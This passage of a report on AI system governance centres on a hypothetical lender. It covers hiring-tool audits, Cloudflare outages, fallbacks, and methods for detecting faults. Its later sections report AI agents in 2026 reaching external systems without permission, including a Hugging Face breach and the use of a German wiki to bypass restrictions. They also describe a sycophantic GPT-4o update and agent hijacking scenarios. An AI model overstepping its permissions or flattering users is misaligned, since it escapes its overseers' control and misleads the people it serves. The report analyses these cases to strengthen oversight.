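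The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

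Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

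For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The searches could not show how many employers without a report had broken the law, because an employer might have had no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or hidden a bad result.

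An employer could save money by hiding a bad audit result. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published audit could cost much more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with worse figures did not publish them.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. In this larger collection of 116 audits from 31 organisations, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true figures could be worse, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants.

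Suppose another 20 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They recognise that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants resembled the rest, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

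Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real cases, and it sets no requirements for that data. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains hardly any of its own decisions. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although faults are hardest to notice in these groups.

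Under Local Law 144, the employer, or the company that sold it the tool, chose the auditor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors, but it excludes people who work for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in either company. Many of the people interviewed for *Auditing Work* nevertheless had existing relationships with the companies they audited, and they disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise a client. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such rule. Some employers had one of their other departments do the audit.

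Even conscientious auditors depended on others for data. Vendors withheld it, and some clients had signed confidentiality agreements that blocked access. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that their own firm would never do this.

The city did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, where the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems.

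The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, expects stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement would help with poor audits, but it would not change who decides whether a tool needs an audit.

None of this shows that audits can't work, because in New York the companies under review controlled almost every step, from deciding whether they needed an audit to choosing the auditor and publishing the results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit each audit to a public register and keep old ones available, since some companies had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

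The lender is in much the same position as those employers. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, without an outside body, so whether to have an independent audit is largely up to the lender. If it wants an audit that outsiders will believe, its board, rather than the head of credit risk who approved the model, should choose the auditor. Before anyone knows the result, the board should also commit to publishing it.

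### What a clean report does not certify

Companies often claim more than their audits support. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not say how many applicants from each group it covered. Another problem was that one auditor passed tools even when the sex or race of most applicants was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

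Suppose the lender's auditor finds no errors in 300 random applications from September. Her report supports only the claim that version 3.1 of the document reader misread fewer than about 1% of that month's applications. Even then, up to 200 people a day could have had their income misread, and all of them could belong to the same small group. The result does not extend to a version the lender installs in October.

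A clean report on the reader does not cover the other components either. The scoring model may misjudge applicants whose incomes the reader extracted perfectly, and the pricing model may still treat a twelve-month risk as the risk over three years. To find that mismatch, the auditor would have to follow whole applications from the uploaded payslip to the final interest rate. The report also does not show that staff could switch the reader off within an hour if it failed. They can find that out only by practising.

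## Dividing a platform so that one component can fail alone

The lender's staff can switch off a faulty document reader and keep the rest of the platform running only if the other components can work without it. In November 2025, Cloudflare, a US company that delivers web pages and blocks attacks for other companies' websites, learned that much of its network could not work without one machine-learning component.

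### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Each request to a website that uses Cloudflare passes through a proxy, software that applies the website's settings. One module of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to give the request a bot score, which estimates whether a program sent it. Websites can use the score to block bots. The model needs a feature file, which lists the traits it uses, and Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes.

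On 18 November, a faulty feature file stopped traffic that the proxy could have delivered without a bot score. The table follows Cloudflare's account (2025), with times in UTC, and adds, for each step, a boundary that would have contained the failure.

| What happened | Boundary that would have held |
|---|---|
| At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in a database. The query that built the feature file did not say which part of the database it wanted, and began to return duplicate features. | A query that names the part it wants |
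| The file grew past 200 features, the most the module could load. The model normally used about 60. | A size check before the file goes out |
| The file spread rapidly to the whole network. | Release to a few machines first |
| The module could not load the file and crashed. | Continued use of the previous file |
| The proxy returned an error page for requests that went through the module. | Delivery of the request without a score |
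| Other Cloudflare services that relied on the proxy failed, and many customers could not log in to their control panel. | A login route that does not rely on the proxy |

A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) singled out two of these boundaries. The module should have had safe settings to fall back on when the new file was bad, and the proxy should have delivered requests when the module failed. The company thinks customers would then probably have noticed nothing.

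The first errors appeared at 11:28, but engineers did not restore an earlier file across the network until 14:30. For a while, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

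Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real visitors. The lender could make the same mistake. If its document reader crashes and the connecting software fills in an income of 0 euros, the scoring model will refuse almost everyone. The connecting software should mark a missing value as missing, so that the next component can hold the application.

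### Mapping what depends on what

The first step in dividing a platform is to list everything each component needs to work. Shared resources matter most, because components that depend on the same resource can fail together even if they never exchange data.

| Resource the lender's components share | Users | Effect of losing or blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model from an outside supplier | Document reader, customer-service agent | Nobody reads applications or answers customers |
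| Customer database | Fraud filter, scoring model, agent | Lending and customer service both stop |
| Password for the payment system | Connecting software, agent | Blocking the agent also blocks loan payouts |
| Security certificate | All six | Everything stops on the day it expires |

In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his work leading a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that helps customers during security incidents. He finds that AI systems create many accounts and keys that never appear in a company's inventory. When staff have to act, they improvise, and may stop an agent halfway through a task and corrupt data that other systems use, or restore an old model that dependent services cannot work with. Saul gives no figures for how often this happens. He recommends recording which business function each key supports and who is responsible for it, then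 listing the ways to contain each component and how each would affect the business. AWS's *Multi-Region fundamental 3* also recommends giving certificates different expiry dates.

The map should also show which dependencies are hard. In AWS's *Availability*, a dependency is hard if its interruption also interrupts the system that uses it, and soft if the system can compensate. The availability of a system with hard dependencies is the product of the individual availabilities. If all six of the lender's components must work, and each is available 99.9% of the time, the platform's availability is:

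0.999⁶ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

A year has 8,760 hours, so the platform fails for about 52 of them, compared with just under 9 for a single component.

The customer-service agent plays no part in loan decisions. If applications never wait for it, lending depends on only five components and fails for about 44 hours a year. If the document reader also has a fallback that works 99% of the time, and the two fail independently, both are down 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.001%, of the time, and lending fails for about 35 hours a year. But if both use the same supplier's language model, one outage at the supplier can stop both.

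These figures are rough because, as AWS's *Availability with dependencies* cautions, availability numbers are estimates and some dependencies publish none. The formula also measures only downtime. A document reader that misreads 400 applications a day is still "available", so a platform can have excellent availability and still make bad decisions.

### Separating resources

Once the map is complete, the lender can give components separate servers, memory, databases and allowances with suppliers. Suppose its contract allows 600 requests a minute to the language model. If the document reader cannot read a batch of blurred payslips and keeps retrying, it may use all 600 and leave none for the agent. Limiting the reader to 450 and reserving 150 for the agent prevents this. Separate allowances do not help if the supplier itself goes down, so the lender would need a second supplier to cover that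 case.

The lender can also separate groups of users. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes running independent copies of a service for different groups of customers, including one that serves only customers on its free plan. The lender could run one copy of its scoring model for applications through its own website and another for applications from brokers. If a bad data feed from a broker crashes the broker copy, people can still apply through the website.

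### Identities and permissions

An agent needs stricter limits than the other components because it takes actions. In spring 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and only the permissions its task requires. If several agents share a key, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them, and staff cannot cancel it for one agent without stopping the others.

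The guidance from ASD's ACSC, an Australian agency, and its partners illustrates the risk with hypothetical cases. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions, allowing the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

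In another case, closer to the lender's, a customer-support agent's permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who controls the agent's scheduling tool uses those old permissions to reach sensitive account functions. Because the company has put few barriers between its agents, the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The lender can avoid this by having the harness check every refund when the agent requests it. The refund must go to the customer in the current conversation, match a fee the lender charged and not exceed 200 euros. A daily limit of 12,000 euros on total refunds caps the worst case, whatever the agent does. The agent should not be able to change these limits.

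The guidance also recommends human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would be expensive, and says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. It advises putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. To make mistakes easier to undo, the lender could credit refunds to the customer's loan account, where staff can correct them, instead of sending money to a bank account. It could also pay out approved loans the next morning, so that staff have a night to catch a mistake, although a signed contract may still bind the lender.

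The agencies warn that one error can spread through a whole system when its components are interconnected. In their example, a small flaw makes agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. The agencies recommend using separate agents for separate functions, placing controls at every handover, and analyzing the whole system as well as its parts.

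Some of this advice is hard to apply. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to approve moderately risky actions, but agents that run on similar models can fail on the same inputs, as Reid and colleagues pointed out. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this would rule out the lender's agent, which sees customers' accounts and moves money. The lender could come closer to following this advice by letting the agent propose refunds and having ordinary software pay only those that match a recorded double charge. The guidance contains no data on incidents or costs to show which of its recommendations matter most.

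### Checking what passes between components

Each component should check its inputs before using them. If the document reader extracts an income of 240 euros and a rent of 800, the scoring model can hold the application, because few people pay more than three times their income in rent. The pricing model should accept a probability of default only if it comes with a period, such as twelve months or the whole term of the loan. This would expose a mismatch between the periods the two models use, which neither model's own tests can detect.

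Empty values need particular care. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that requested a list of customers' internet addresses awaiting deletion. The request left one value blank, and the receiving software treated it as a request for all addresses of that type, which the program then began deleting. Rejecting requests with blank values would have stopped it, as would an hourly limit on how many addresses a program could delete. At the lender, a request for fees to refund should fail if it contains no customer number.

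Checks like these catch only values that are impossible or very unlikely. If the reader misreads 2,400 euros as 2,100, the figure looks normal and passes.

### Choosing a fallback for each component

When staff switch off a component, something else has to do its work, or the platform has to do without it.

| Option | Capacity | Accuracy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Full | Known from past results, often slightly lower | Minutes, if it is still installed and accepts today's data |
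| Fixed rules | Full | Lower, but staff can predict every result | Minutes, if somebody keeps the rules up to date |
| Human queue | Small | High for reading payslips, less certain for judging risk | Hours or days, depending on how many trained staff are free |
| Feature switched off | None | No wrong answers, but no right ones either | Immediate |

An older version is usually the best replacement for a component that fails after an update. It does not help if the fault is in a data feed that both versions use, or if the older version has the same defect.

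To plan for a human queue, the lender needs to know how long each case takes. The minutes per case in the next table are assumptions, as are the working day of 420 minutes and the 1,000 customer messages a day.

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Cases a day × minutes each | Staff needed to do it all by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Previous version | Clerks type in the figures | 20,000 × 4 | 191 |
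| Fraud filter | Fixed rules, such as a list of stolen identities | Approve loans but hold the money | 20,000 × 6 | 286 |
| Credit-scoring model | Last month's version | Scorecard with ten questions | 20,000 × 15 | 715 |
| Pricing model | Fixed table of interest rates | Staff set the rates | 8,000 × 2 | 39 |
| Customer-service agent | Agent answers questions, staff handle refunds | Staff answer everything | 1,000 × 6 | 15 |
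| Connecting software | Previous version | Store applications and process them later | Not practical by hand | – |

If the lender can reassign 40 employees, they could do the agent's work and just barely do the pricing model's. They could not keep up with the work of the document reader, the fraud filter or the scoring model. With the reader off, 40 clerks can process 4,200 applications a day, so the backlog grows by 15,800 a day. After three days, 47,400 people are waiting, more than eleven days' work for the clerks.

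If those applicants went to other lenders, the lender would forgo 632,000 euros a day, about ten times the 60,000 euros that the reader's fault costs. A human queue is therefore a poor replacement for the reader, but it works well alongside the previous version. The 40 clerks could handle the documents that version cannot read, as long as these make up no more than 21% of applications.

If a component that checks requests fails and the lender has neither an older version nor fixed rules to replace it, the platform can either fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing them. The lender has to choose which. Cloudflare now uses the last working settings where it can. Otherwise, it decides for each case whether reduced service is better than none. It chose to fail open for its bot module because letting some unwanted bots reach a website is better than making the website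 unavailable.

The choice is harder for the fraud filter. Suppose 100 applications a day are fraudulent and each would cost 3,000 euros. Failing open would then cost up to 300,000 euros a day, and more once fraudsters noticed. Failing closed would forgo up to 800,000 euros of earnings. For a short outage, it is better to approve loans conditionally and hold the money until they pass the fraud check.

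### Gradual release

With gradual release, staff give a new version a small share of the work, compare its results with those of the old version and increase the share in steps. This limits the damage a fault can do before anybody finds it. If the faulty document reader handles only 5% of applications, or 1,000 a day, it misreads an extra 20 a day instead of an extra 400. If staff notice the fault after two days and restore the old version, it has cost 6,000 euros instead of 120,000.

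The lender should choose the 5% at random, so that the group resembles its other applicants. Even then, a fault that affects few people may escape notice. In the audit example, 100 applications a day include foreign payslips. Only about five of these would reach the new version, which would misread two of them. The lender could send it a larger share of the foreign payslips or keep the overall share at 5% for longer. Gradual release helps less with the scoring model, because a month is too short to show whether borrowers will repay.

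Both new software and new configuration, the settings and data files that control how software behaves, should be released gradually. Before November 2025, Cloudflare released only software this way, and the same weakness contributed to its outage on 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually releasing one change when they found that an internal test tool did not support it. They switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change triggered an old bug, and 28% of the company's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The lender should therefore be as careful with a new prompt, fee table or risk limit as with a new model.

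Cloudflare has since extended gradual release to most internal configuration, with an automatic return to the old settings if something goes wrong. It says that a file like the one in November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. The clean-up program in February 2026 also worked step by step, which allowed an engineer to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer address blocks. But restoring them took more than four hours, partly because the database that held customers' settings also controlled the live network. Gradual release limits how far a fault spreads, but the lender still needs a way to undo what the fault has already changed.

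### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback is duplication. The lender has to keep an older reader installed, maintain a scorecard it hopes never to use and perhaps pay a second language-model supplier. AWS's *Availability* notes that very high availability also slows development, because every change needs more testing.

Gradual release slows the spread of repairs as well as faults. If the faulty reader already handles all applications and the lender sends only 5% of them to its replacement on the first day, the faulty reader still handles the other 95%, which costs 57,000 euros. An emergency repair therefore needs a faster route, and quickly returning to a version that worked last week is safer than quickly installing a new one.

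Strict permissions can also lock out the people who have to repair the system. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its own security controls slowed staff trying to reach the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026.

Fallbacks can decay when nobody uses them. Amazon almost never relies on fallbacks, and AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why with an outage from about 2001. Amazon's website showed delivery times, which its web servers read from a cache, a fast temporary copy of the data. If the cache failed, the servers queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the servers sent so many requests that the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped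 worldwide because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery times.

Off switches can decay in the same way. The one Cloudflare used in December 2025 had worked several times before, but nobody had applied it to that type of rule. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours such switches because every system eventually behaves in ways its operators did not expect.

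AWS prefers making the main component more reliable, or running the main and backup methods all the time so that both keep working. The first option is of limited use to the lender, because testing cannot rule out faults in a learned model. The lender's previous document reader also avoids much of the danger AWS describes, because it handled every application until the last update. That advantage fades as document formats and the surrounding software change.

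The lender could keep the older reader ready by sending it every application for one hour a month. That is about 833 applications if they arrive evenly through the day. If the older version misreads 1% more of them, each test causes about eight extra errors and costs 1,250 euros, or 15,000 a year. Sending it only 5% of applications for that hour would be cheaper, but would not reveal a failure like Amazon's, which happened only when every server switched to the fallback at once.

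## Detecting a fault quickly

The lender can switch back to its previous document reader within minutes, but only after somebody notices that the current one misreads payslips. Until then, the fault costs 60,000 euros a day. How soon staff notice depends largely on which signals they watch.

### Signals in order of arrival

| Signal | Example at the lender | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
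| Service errors | The reader crashes or responds too slowly | Seconds to minutes | A wrong answer that arrives on time causes no error |
| Changed inputs | More applicants have high incomes | Hours to a day | The change may be harmless |
| Changed outputs | The share of approvals falls | Hours to a day | Ordinary variation hides small faults |
| Human spot checks | A clerk compares payslips with the extracted incomes | One to several days | Clerks can check only a small share |
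| Complaints | A refused applicant says her income is wrong | Days to months | Most people who suffer harm never complain |
| True outcomes | A borrower repays or defaults | Months to years | Refused applicants have no outcome |

The reader's fault causes no service errors, because it returns 240 euros as promptly as 2,400. It also hardly changes the outputs. In the earlier estimate, the lender wrongly refuses 120 people a day and wrongly approves 24, so its 8,000 daily approvals fall by 96. Chance alone makes daily approvals vary with a standard deviation of about 69 (√(20,000 × 0.4 × 0.6)). Weekends and advertising add more variation, so nobody would notice 96 fewer approvals in one day.

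Complaints are little better for detecting the fault. If one in 50 of the wrongly refused applicants complains, the lender receives two or three extra complaints a day. Loans to the 24 people who cannot afford them account for four-fifths of the cost, but few people complain about being approved.

Missing log entries can also indicate a fault. In November 2025, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, reorganised some of its software, and a missing setting stopped part of it from recording events in customers' audit logs. OpenAI had no alert for a fall in log entries, and a second fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It learned of the problem from customers on 19 February 2026, at least 81 days after the problem began. Engineers fixed the setting in just over two hours but could not recover details of who had performed the unrecorded actions. The lender's document reader handles about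 830 applications an hour, so an hour with no log entries should trigger an alert.

### Six categories of monitoring

The lender needs to watch for more than misread payslips. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The report, which the US standards institute NIST published as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The next table gives an example from the lender for each category.

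| Category | What it measures | Example at the lender | A problem the report lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of payslips misread | Correct answers for comparison come late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | The reader's response time | Logs lie scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often credit officers overrule the score | Researchers know little about how people and AI influence each other |
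| Security | Where attackers or users could abuse the system | Instructions hidden in customers' messages | Some models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether refusal letters give specific reasons | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether refusals drive a whole district to expensive lenders | Reports of single incidents miss harm spread over thousands of people |

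Some problems affect every category. The workshop participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and said that companies share too little information about incidents. Companies that use AI often cannot see inside a supplier's model, and many lack the money and experts that monitoring requires.

The gaps also differ by category. Practitioners mostly asked how to measure functionality, but for compliance they more often asked what to measure. Workshop participants raised human factors more often than the papers did, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that research has neglected the subject. However, the report collects opinions and does not measure how often any of these gaps causes a company to miss a fault.

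For the lender, the delay in learning the correct answers mainly affects the scoring model, because borrowers take months or years to repay. Until staff can compare a model's outputs with the correct answers, they often monitor its inputs instead.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

A common measure of changed inputs is the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide an input into bands and compare each band's share of applications now, aᵢ, with its share in an earlier period, eᵢ:

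PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose the lender advertises to higher earners, and the incomes of its applicants change like this:

| Net monthly income | Share before | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,000 euros | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 euros | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Above 3,000 euros | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

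The PSI is about 0.06. Credit analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, but these limits are conventions that don't account for the number of applications. With three bands and 20,000 applications in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.0002, so it can't explain the change in the table.

A real change in the inputs does not always make decisions worse. If the scoring model's training data included many borrowers who earn more than 3,000 euros, it may score the new applicants as accurately as the old ones. The index shows only that the applicants are different, so staff still have to check whether the model scores them accurately.

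Decisions can also be wrong when inputs look stable. Suppose 300 of the 400 extra misreadings each day drop a digit, so that 2,400 euros becomes 240. Half of these applicants are already in the lowest band, below 2,000 euros, so only 150 move into it, and its share rises from 0.5 to 0.5075. The PSI is again about 0.0002, no more than chance produces.

The inputs can also stay the same while the risk associated with them changes. If rents rise sharply, people who earn 2,400 euros may default more often than they used to. The model still estimates their risk at 2%, every band keeps its share and the PSI is zero. The lender will find out only when borrowers miss payments.

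A count designed to catch a likely fault can work much better than a general index. Suppose 20 applications a day normally show an income below 500 euros, and a fault that drops digits raises this to 320. That is about 13 an hour instead of one, which staff could notice the same morning. To find plausible errors, such as 2,100 instead of 2,400, staff still have to compare the income with the payslip.

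### Adding up small daily excesses

Suppose clerks check 200 randomly chosen files a day. They normally find two misreadings (1%), and with the fault they find six on average (3%). One day with five misreadings proves little, but several such days in a row are strong evidence. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the daily excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

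Here xₜ is the number of misreadings on day t, and k is an allowance that the lender sets halfway between the normal and the faulty number, at four. On most normal days, xₜ is below four and the sum stays at or near zero. With the fault, it rises by about two a day. The test raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, here five standard deviations of the normal daily count:

5 × √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 7.0

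At two a day, the sum needs 3.5 days to reach the limit, so the alarm comes after about four days. One possible sequence is:

| Day | Misreadings in 200 files | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Last day before the fault | 3 | 0 + 3 − 4 is negative, so 0 |
| First day of the fault | 6 | 0 + 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Second day | 7 | 2 + 7 − 4 = 5 |
| Third day | 5 | 5 + 5 − 4 = 6 |
| Fourth day | 6 | 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, alarm |

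If the clerks check 1,000 files a day, they expect 10 misreadings normally and 30 with the fault, so the allowance is 20. The limit rises only to 15.7 because chance matters less in a larger sample. With the fault, the sum grows by 10 a day, so the alarm comes after about two days.

A simpler rule would raise an alarm when a single day's count is more than five standard deviations above normal. With 200 files, that takes ten misreadings in one day. During the fault, this happens on only 8% of days, so the lender would wait about 12 days on average for an alarm.

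The cumulative-sum test depends on knowing the normal error rate. If the lender first measures it while the reader is faulty, the test will use 3% as the normal rate. At the NIST workshops, participants asked whether companies had established such baselines, and called for agreed limits beyond which staff must act.

### Delay and false alarms

A lower limit gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. For 200 files a day, if each misreading is independent of the others, the figures are:

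| Limit, in standard deviations | Typical delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 days | About two a year |
| 3 | 3 days | One in about six years |
| 5 | 4 days | Less than one a century |

In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because misreadings come in batches. If one large employer changes its payslip, dozens of files may fail on the same day.

For a single test, the lowest of the three limits is best. It finds the fault two days sooner than the highest, which saves 120,000 euros, but it leads to two unnecessary investigations a year. A clerk can start each investigation by checking another 500 files, which takes just over a working day at one minute per file. About five misreadings would suggest a false alarm, and about 15 would confirm the fault.

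The lender could also save two days by keeping the highest limit and checking 1,000 files instead of 200. At one minute per file, the extra 800 checks would need almost two clerks, which comes to about 139,000 euros a year if a clerk costs 200 euros a day. With one such fault every two years, the checks would save an average of only 60,000 euros a year. Lowering the limit saves the same two days for much less money.

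If the lender ran a hundred tests with the lowest limit, it would get about 200 false alarms a year, or four a week, and staff would soon ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff did with its warning e-mails. The lender should keep low limits for the few components whose faults cost the most per day, and set higher limits for the rest.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Favourable measurements can hide a fault if they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also reinforced users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had several results before the launch:

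| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | The launch process had none |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the experts' impressions. It released the update, mainly because users in the trial had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

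The launch began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's general instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the fault and two more to end it. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

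The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its user trials also rely partly on these ratings, so the model was tested partly on the approval it had partly been trained to earn. Participants at the NIST workshops warned of this problem, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

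OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the tests or ratings, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch based on expert judgement, even when other results look good.

The lender could make the same mistake with its customer-service agent. An agent that refunds every disputed fee will get excellent ratings from customers, so the lender also needs a measure that does not depend on customer approval, such as the share of refunds that match a recorded double charge. It should also let the complaints officers try each new version and give them the authority to delay it.

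### How long unauthorised actions by agents went unnoticed

Agents can act outside their permissions without producing an error or a bad rating. In 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached external systems without permission. All the cases in this table happened while developers or their partners were testing models, sometimes with reduced safeguards, so the delays may differ for products in ordinary use.

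| Case | Unauthorised action | Discovery | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Affected organisations on 27 July |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | By 11 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face by 21 July |
| OpenAI's model and statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | August | Australian government on 10 September |
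| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | On or after 25 July | 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August |

Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to discover the earliest of three incidents, but spent very little of that time searching. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in the records for up to three months. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

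The UK institute was already monitoring its systems during the tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute detected unusual data transfers within three days of the start and contained the activity about an hour later. Two of the 19 events it found involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another developer's models.

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company understood them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. A security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team's observation and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*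 (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

For an outside victim, the time to detect a fault includes the developer's delay in reporting it. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the access to Medicare statistics, according to the dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI had known since August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now believes it is better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. The company now monitors models in real time during tests, and Kwon said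 this had enabled it to notify the state of New South Wales of another case within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

How a company classifies an event can also affect how quickly it tells others. In June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki without permission. Nolan (2026) writes that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and that employees said they had known for weeks. The confirmation came about 11 weeks after 19 June, the date of one agent's message in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, because it affected the security of other companies, and had disclosed it within a day. It regarded the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted in ways nobody intended.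 This distinction made little difference to the wiki's administrator, who was deleting the agents' pages.

These delays come only from incidents that somebody discovered. Actions that remain undetected have no end date, so the true average is probably longer.

The lender can require its language-model supplier to report any incident that may affect it within 48 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. The lender should also compare the payment system's refunds with the recorded fees every hour, because a fault in the agent could use up the entire daily refund limit of 12,000 euros before a weekly review.

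### AI models as monitors

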